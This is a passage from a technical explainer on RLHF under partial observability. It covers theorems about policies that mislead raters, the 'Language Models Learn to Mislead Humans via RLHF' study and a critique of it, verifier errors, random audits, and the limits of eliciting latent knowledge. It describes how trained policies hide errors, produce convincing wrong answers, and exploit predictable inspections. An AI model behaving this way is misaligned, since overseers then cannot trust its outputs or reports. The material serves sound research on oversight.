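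The algebra holds for any two policies where one looks better to the rater but is worse, however she arrives at her estimates. The assumptions of deterministic observations and the Bradley–Terry model are needed only to show that training maximises V_obs. The theorem also doesn't depend on intent, because "deceptive" is defined by the rater's errors and the policy's returns. A policy can therefore meet the definition without representing anyone's beliefs.

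The theorem doesn't show how far the trained policy's true return can fall below the best, but the same regrouping gives a limit when the rater's errors are bounded. If she never overestimates a trajectory by more than 0.2 or underestimates one by more than 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.3. Without such bounds, it can be large.

### When the rater is too sceptical

In the second example, the assistant has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A working NumPy is worth 5 and a failed installation is worth −1. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A verbose setting also records success, but it produces a long log that the rater would rather not see, which subtracts 1 from the payoff.

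Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and let d be the probability the rater assigns to NumPy being installed when the log is silent. The table gives returns relative to stopping after Python.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return, d = 0.9 | Apparent return, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try NumPy, default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Try NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

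The trusting rater trains the assistant not to attempt the installation, because she usually credits it with one anyway. This is deceptive inflation. Under the formal definitions it is also overjustification, although the assistant doesn't justify anything in the ordinary sense, because not trying lowers the true return and avoids the successful installations that she slightly undervalues.

The sceptical rater teaches the assistant to use verbose logs. This lowers E⁻ from 2.25 to 0 but also lowers true return from 2 to 1.5, so the behaviour is overjustification alone. The assistant switches between the two policies where 5d = 1.5, or d = 0.3.

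No value of d makes the default log look best. Not trying always leaves a silent log, while trying leaves a silent log half the time and an error message the other half. So finding raters with the right amount of trust isn't enough.

A rater's scepticism can also cause worse problems than a long log. In the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, h = 0.9 and c = 1, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1. But the rater suspects that the log conceals a failure, so stopping has an apparent return of −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error has a true and apparent return of −2.5, the highest apparent return of the three policies. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that fails 90% of the time, because logging the failure shows the rater that it isn't hiding one.

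The simulations of the NumPy example matched the predicted threshold in all but four settings, where the assistant used verbose logs although the theory predicted that it wouldn't attempt the installation. A likely reason is that the learner gave each state a single fixed reward, whereas matching the apparent returns would require the penalty for a failed installation to be 1 if Python was missing and 1 + 5d if Python was installed.

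These simulations confirm the calculations for an artificial rater whose beliefs the experimenters chose, so they don't show what people believe when they read a log.

### More comparisons and other training methods

When two trajectories produce identical logs, the rater gives them identical feedback, so more comparisons can't reveal which is better. Telling the learner what the rater believes helps in some cases, but in others several return functions still fit her choices equally well.

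Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because the implied rewards that best explain the raters' choices are the apparent returns. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to it with an earlier theorem about inverse preference learning, a more general technique.

The rater can't always solve the problem by choosing differently, either. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, adapted here to the coding assistant. The assistant can repair a program, fake the repair, or give up. A successful repair and a fake leave the same clean log, but a repair occasionally fails and leaves the same log as giving up. Even if repairing is the best action, no preference between the logs makes it score highest. If the rater favours the clean log, faking scores higher because it produces that log more reliably. If she favours the other log, giving up scores higher because it always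 produces that one. If she rates the logs equally, all three actions score the same.

A policy may even hide problems it didn't cause. In another example, some tasks start badly by chance, and the policy gives up a reward later in the task so that the rater can't distinguish the bad start from a better one.

### A rater who knows the policy

The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy the assistant follows and how likely each action is to succeed, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues prove that V_obs(π) = V(π) in this case, even if observations are random. She can overestimate some trajectories and underestimate others, but these errors average to zero under the correct probabilities.

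In the CUDA example, a rater who knows that the assistant hides its errors also knows that it never stops after installing the drivers. A log with nothing about CUDA then always means a failure, so h = 1. The apparent return of hiding errors falls from 4.5 to its true return of 3, so logging errors looks better. She could even judge such a policy without a log, by calculating its expected return.

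Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The rater's beliefs would also have to change with every update to the policy. A reward model fitted to her earlier choices would still reflect her old beliefs while the assistant learned to hide more errors.

### Evidence from people

In the model, raters can't see some of what happened. People also miss things in front of them because they have too little time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a language model's mistakes harder for raters with little time to catch, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

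In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other task was to write Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and problems averaged 34 tests each. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues used automated rewards instead of human raters during training. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and one to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they watched how people check code and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness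 did (0.49).

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. The 35 people who judged answers to the questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

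| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't reflect a change in which questions they failed.

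We can estimate E⁺ and E⁻ from these figures. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, E⁺ is the share of all outputs that raters wrongly approve, and E⁻ is the share they wrongly reject. The approval rate minus the rate of correct outputs equals E⁺ − E⁻, and the raters' error rate equals E⁺ + E⁻. If correctness didn't change, E⁺ rose by about 14 points for the programs while E⁻ stayed the same. For the questions with the task-specific reward, E⁺ rose by about 11 points and E⁻ by about 5, so the raters also rejected more correct answers.

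The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both models, but spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the raters in the three settings. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

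After training, the question-answering model argued for wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' simple tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its rater caught the error.

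### Missing information in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the questions saw the passage. Each judged an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The training code also cut the policy's passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

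Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting and at first got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

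This weakens the claim that standard training produces the effect, because developers would normally give a reward model the text it needs. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check long texts either, but the Wen paper doesn't mention this.

The missing passage makes the experiment more relevant to the theory because a reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a rater with a partial view, and this one rewarded arguments for sounding right. The missing passage also makes the experiment less relevant, because Lang and colleagues assume that the policy observes everything. This policy lacked the passage too, so it usually couldn't have given a correct answer for good reasons. The rerun restored the passage to both the policy and the reward model, so it doesn't show which omission mattered more.

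Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people, so the programming result still largely stands. It is also the closest to the theory, since a correct program and a wrong one get the same reward if they pass the same two tests. However, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

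The trained model had higher approval and a higher E⁺ than the untrained one, so it meets the definition of deceptive inflation. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, which compares the trained policy with the best possible one. It doesn't test overjustification either, because it doesn't measure what is lost by giving raters more evidence. The raters' observations weren't deterministic, since what a hurried reader notices varies from one reading to the next.

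Two later papers support parts of this account. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that human-feedback training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of an output and shows them to the rater before asking for feedback. In a study with people recruited online, a policy trained this way did better than one trained with ordinary RLHF, both in true utility and in the ratings people gave in hindsight.

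## What partial feedback cannot identify, and what further information restores

In the installation examples, the learner treated the rater's choices as if she had seen everything. If it is instead given an exact model of what she sees and what she believes as a result, it can correct for her mistaken beliefs, but it may still be unable to infer what she wants.

Suppose two outcomes leave the same log, and the rater considers them equally likely. Whether the first is worth 10 to her and the second 0, or the reverse, she values the log at 5. She makes the same choices either way, so no amount of feedback can show which outcome the assistant should aim for.

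### The ambiguity in words and symbols

Lang and colleagues work out exactly which values such a learner can't tell apart. Let G list the true return of every trajectory. Let B be a matrix with one row per log, giving the probability the rater assigns to each trajectory after reading that log. The product B·G lists the return she expects from each log, and her choices depend only on the differences between these expected returns.

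Adding a function g to G leaves her choices the same if B·g = 0, meaning that g averages to zero under her beliefs for every log. These functions form the kernel of B, written ker B. In the example, g = (−10, 10) has average 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and adding it turns the values (10, 0) into (0, 10).

Some of these functions can't be real differences in return, because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a list of state rewards into the return of every trajectory. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some list of state rewards can produce. The ambiguity is the overlap of the two sets:

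ker B ∩ im Γ

Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits unlimited comparisons exactly when it equals G plus a member of the ambiguity plus a constant. The comparisons therefore determine G up to a constant if and only if the ambiguity contains only zero.

The restriction to im Γ can remove an ambiguity. Suppose the first of the two outcomes also occurs in another task, where it can be identified from the log. Its reward is the same in both tasks, so the learner can infer that reward from the rater's choices in the second task. The learner can then work out the value of the other outcome from the log that the two outcomes share.

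This removes the ambiguity in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant suppressed errors, her choices fit a value of 10 for both kinds, but they also fit 50 for success with suppression and 0 for success without it. A learner that settles on the second pair will hide its errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

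### Training with a known belief matrix

Lang and colleagues built B into the training loss and tested the method on a simulated rater, using the rater's exact choice probabilities. As before, p is the chance that an installation succeeds, h is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA, and d is the probability the rater assigns to NumPy being installed when the log is silent.

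| Setting | Ordinary training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Tries CUDA and logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.9 | Doesn't try | Tries with the default log | Tries with the default log |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | Uses the verbose log | Tries with the default log | Tries with the default log |

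Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four settings, and ordinary training found it in none. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. The ambiguity remains in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck.

In that setting, the rater still dislikes the best policy because she suspects its log hides a failure. Developers who judged the two methods by her approval would pick the wrong one.

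Developers would also know the matrix B only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed B differs from the true one by at most a small ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ‖G‖ times a factor that depends on B. This factor can be very large when B is close to a matrix that leaves an ambiguity.

For example, suppose two outcomes differ in value by 10, and each can produce either of two logs. The rater gives the better outcome an 80% chance after one log and 20% after the other, so her expected values for the two logs differ by 6. A learner that assumes 81% and 19% infers that the outcomes differ by 6/0.62, or about 9.7. But if her true beliefs are 51% and 49%, her expected values differ by only 0.2. A learner that makes the same one-point error, assuming 52% and 48%, then infers a difference of 0.2/0.04, or 5, which is half the true difference.

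### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that a rater thinks in terms of a few features, such as whether a program works. Nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a computer, and developers couldn't write them down if people did. Each trajectory has a true strength for every feature, and each observation leads the rater to believe that the features have certain strengths. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each weighted by how much she values that feature. Her feedback is the same sum computed with the strengths she believes.

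One of their examples is an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping.

The same calculation works for the coding assistant. Suppose the rater values a working program at 10 and a tidy log at 1. When she sees a faked repair with a tidy log, she believes both features are present and gives it a score of 11. She gives a score of 1 to a tidy log that admits failure. If the learner has data on her beliefs in both cases, it can subtract the second score from the first to get the value of a working program, 10. It can then calculate that the faked repair, which provides only a tidy log, is worth 1.

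This requires enough variety in her beliefs. If she believes that a program works exactly when its log is tidy, we can infer from her scores only that the two features together are worth 11, not what a tidy log is worth when the program is broken. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. In particular, it is complete if every combination of feature strengths that really occurs is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes occur.

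The learner also doesn't need her exact list of features. A different model can replace hers if it is complete and can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that hers allows. Lang and Forré call this covering, and show that it holds when a linear map takes the substitute's features to hers and agrees with her beliefs about the observations. They suggest building the substitute from a large language model's internal representations, because related research has found linear maps from such representations to interpretable features. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so it remains unknown whether a language model's features would match a rater's beliefs where she is mistaken.

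### Which losses a signal can reveal

A learner doesn't need all of this information, because it only has to identify the better policy. If each return function in the ambiguity changes the returns of two policies by the same amount, feedback still determines which is better.

The theory of partial monitoring studies this question in general. In each round, the learner picks one of a finite list of actions and incurs a loss it may never see. It receives a signal that depends on its action and on the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is whether a program works or is broken. Accepting the program has losses (0, 1) in these two states and rejecting it has losses (1, 0), so the loss from accepting minus the loss from rejecting is (−1, 1).

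Each signal also has a vector, with a 1 for every state that produces it. The learner can estimate the average difference in loss from the signal frequencies if (−1, 1) is a weighted sum of the signal vectors. With no feedback, the only signal has the vector (1, 1), and no multiple of this equals (−1, 1). The learner therefore can't tell whether accepting or rejecting is better, so in the worst case its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

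Now suppose the learner can also order a full inspection, at a loss of 1 in either state. The inspection has signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and subtracting the first from the second gives (−1, 1). The problem is then globally observable, meaning that the learner can use the signals from all the actions together to estimate the difference in loss between any two actions that could be best. But inspecting is never the best action, so each inspection adds to the learner's regret. If the learner inspects m times, it loses about m, and its estimate of the average difference may still be off by about 1/√m, which can add about that much regret in each later round. The total, m + T/√m, is smallest when m is about T^(2/3), and regret grows at that rate.

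If accepting a program also reveals whether it works, the problem is locally observable, meaning the learner can compare two close competitors using only those two actions and any others that tie with them for best. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret then grows like √T. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000, compared with 10,000 when the learner relies on separate inspections that add to regret, and 1,000,000 without feedback.

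These conditions assume that the learner knows how signals depend on the hidden state. In the example at the start of this section, the two outcomes always produce the same log, so no amount of feedback from the rater can distinguish them.

### When accepted errors grow

A program that checks answers can also fail to distinguish correct outputs from some wrong ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a checker that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones, giving all of them a reward of 1, as in the experiments with planted false positives.

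Let s be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are correct is then the acceptance rate times 1 − s. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while s rises from 60% to 70%, correct outputs still increase from 20% to 24%. If acceptance then rises to 90% and s to 80%, correct outputs fall to 18%, although reward has risen in both steps.

Moya and colleagues derive when s grows under exact policy gradients. Let v_G, v_H and v_N be the average of ∇ log π over correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Then s increases exactly when

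(v_H − v_G)·(v_G − v_N) + s|v_H − v_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. The second term is never negative. It reflects the reward from accepted errors themselves, so it grows as they become more common, if the averages stay the same.

In the simplest case, the policy has one output of each kind and a separate parameter for each. The condition then reduces to whether the accepted error is already more common than the correct output. The policy gradient raises each rewarded output's parameter in proportion to that output's probability, so the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

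They also simulated a policy with shared parameters that started with two-thirds of its outputs accepted. When s started at 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose. Correctness rose and then fell when s started at 30%, and fell throughout when s started at 50%.

### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of training, including every prompt, output, verdict, gradient and policy, doesn't guarantee that developers can detect accepted errors. Neither the checker's verdicts nor anything else in training depends on which accepted outputs are correct, so two worlds that differ only in this respect produce the same record.

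As a result, if an alarm based on the record goes off 30% of the time when there are accepted errors, it also goes off 30% of the time when every accepted output is correct.

The second consequence holds even if developers know that some accepted outputs are wrong. Swapping the correct and incorrect accepted outputs in any such world gives a second world with the same record. A deterministic method labels each accepted output the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong about that output in one of them. A method that guesses at random is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

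The swap also rules out any guarantee that an update will reduce accepted errors without losing correct outputs, because an update that does this in one world does the opposite in the other. Adding a KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee, since it limits how far the policy moves but doesn't identify which accepted outputs are wrong. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of worlds to prove their regret bound.

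These results concern guarantees that hold whatever the truth is. A monitor can work well on a particular task if its designers know something about correctness that the checker doesn't test, because that knowledge rules out some of the possible worlds. For instance, they may know that a program is wrong if it prints the expected answers without computing them.

### Audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted output is truly correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which direction of change would make accepted errors more likely, then move the policy the opposite way. This could also suppress correct outputs, because outputs share parameters, so they first remove the part of the direction that affects the overall acceptance rate. Small steps along the remaining direction leave the acceptance rate unchanged, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

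With exact gradients, and audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces, a strong enough correction makes errors rarer and correct outputs more common. The paper also bounds the share of accepted outputs that are wrong after training for time t:

s(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) s(0) + (D/(4λκ))(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, D is the most that the checker's reward can favour errors over correct outputs, and κ measures how much of the correction remains after the projection. If D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the bound falls towards 10%. Doubling λ lowers this limit to 5%, as long as D and κ stay the same throughout training.

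The experiment tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following given rules, but the checker checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and an error earlier on, so copying the hint passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained to solve the task, to copy the hint and to give answers that the checker rejects. Each run then had 20 rounds with 16 outputs per round. The table shows averages over five runs on new prompts.

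| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, half audited | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

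Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them. Projection helped early on. After five rounds with full auditing, the model was 85.0% correct with projection and 65.6% correct without it. By the end, projection made no clear difference.

This shows how much a few accurate labels can help in a favourable setting. The audits were always right, any accepted output could be audited, and the model already knew how to solve the task. Each correction was at least as large as GRPO's step, so a small number of audits could change the policy substantially.

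### Inspecting a random fraction

A simpler repair changes only the reward. Let r be the cheap verdict on an output and c the true one, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. Inspect each output fully with probability q, and set A to 1 if an inspection takes place and 0 otherwise. The reward is

r + A(c − r)/q

For a given output, A averages q, so the reward averages r + (c − r) = c. On average, the policy gradient therefore points toward higher true value, even if the verdict r has systematic errors that a policy could otherwise exploit.

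The cost is extra noise. A/q has a variance of (1 − q)/q, and (c − r)² is 1 when the cheap verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. If a share g of outputs is good and a share e of cheap verdicts is wrong, the total variance is

g(1 − g) + e(1 − q)/q

If q = 0.05, half of the outputs are correct and 10% of the verdicts r are wrong, the variance is 0.25 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.15. Using Ac/q alone as the reward is also unbiased, but every correct output then adds noise, and the variance is 0.25 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.75. Replacing r with a constant 0.5 gives a variance of 5.0, so part of the improvement comes just from having a sensible baseline.

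Using the reward r also reduces the number of inspections needed. To estimate the share of correct outputs with a standard error of 0.02, developers need about 5,375 outputs and 269 inspections if they use r. If they inspect every output, they need 625 outputs and 625 inspections. If they inspect only some outputs and ignore r, they need about 24,375 outputs and 1,219 inspections.

The noise grows if the policy starts to exploit the cheap rater. An error the rater accepts earns a reward of 1 when nobody inspects it, which happens 19 times in 20, and −19 when somebody does. The average reward is zero, but there is a 66% chance that nobody inspects any of the errors in a group of eight.

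GRPO's standardisation also breaks the guarantee. Suppose four of eight attempts are accepted errors and four are rejected errors, so all eight have a true reward of 0. When nobody inspects the accepted ones, standardisation gives each of them +1. When somebody inspects one, its reward of −19 also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty. Averaged over all possible inspections, accepted errors get about +0.75 instead of zero, so training makes them more common. To avoid this, developers would have to leave out the division by the standard deviation.

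The inspections must also be unpredictable. If the assistant can tell in advance which tasks inspectors will check, its reward on the others is only r. Training then favours working honestly on inspected tasks and exploiting the cheap rater on the rest.

A similar problem arises if some outputs are less likely to be inspected than others. If inspectors check long programs only 1% of the time but the formula still divides by 0.05, a long program that is wrong but accepted earns 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8 on average. Dividing by the true chance of inspection corrects this, provided developers know that chance and it is above zero. Moya and colleagues weight their audits the same way and point out that small chances produce large weights and noisy estimates.

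If the inspectors make mistakes, the average reward reflects their verdict instead of the true one. Random mistakes only weaken the signal, but a policy can exploit systematic mistakes no matter how many inspections there are.

### Honest answers outside training

Even perfect inspection covers only the situations that arise in training. This matters when developers want an assistant to tell them things they can't check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a system to report honestly what it believes about facts hidden from its developers. They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable.

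In Friedl and colleagues' model, an evaluator forms a best guess about each question and rewards answers that match it. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and always misses a certain kind of subtle bug. An assistant that has learned this pattern gets more reward by predicting her label than by saying what it believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes such learnable mistakes in training, every fully capable system will be dishonest on those questions. Mistakes the system can't predict don't have this effect.

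Their main theorem assumes that the training labels contain no mistakes. The engineer now labels every training program correctly but would still miss subtle bugs in some programs outside the training set. An assistant that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts her labels give the same answers in training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only on the programs she would get wrong. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce either assistant, so it can't guarantee honesty.

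The theorem doesn't show that the dishonest system is likely. A real training method could favour honest answers, for example because they are easier to learn, and whether any method does so reliably is an empirical question. The proof also makes idealised assumptions about the system and the questions:

- A fully capable system acts optimally under every change in its environment that the definition covers.
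- The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The system is never wrong about what it directly observes.

The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects only the reward. Dropping the assumption of shared variables would probably make the problem harder, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if the system had no concept matching the question.

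The impossibility applies to training that depends only on behaviour. If developers had a reliable way to identify a system's beliefs from its internal workings, they could reward honesty directly.
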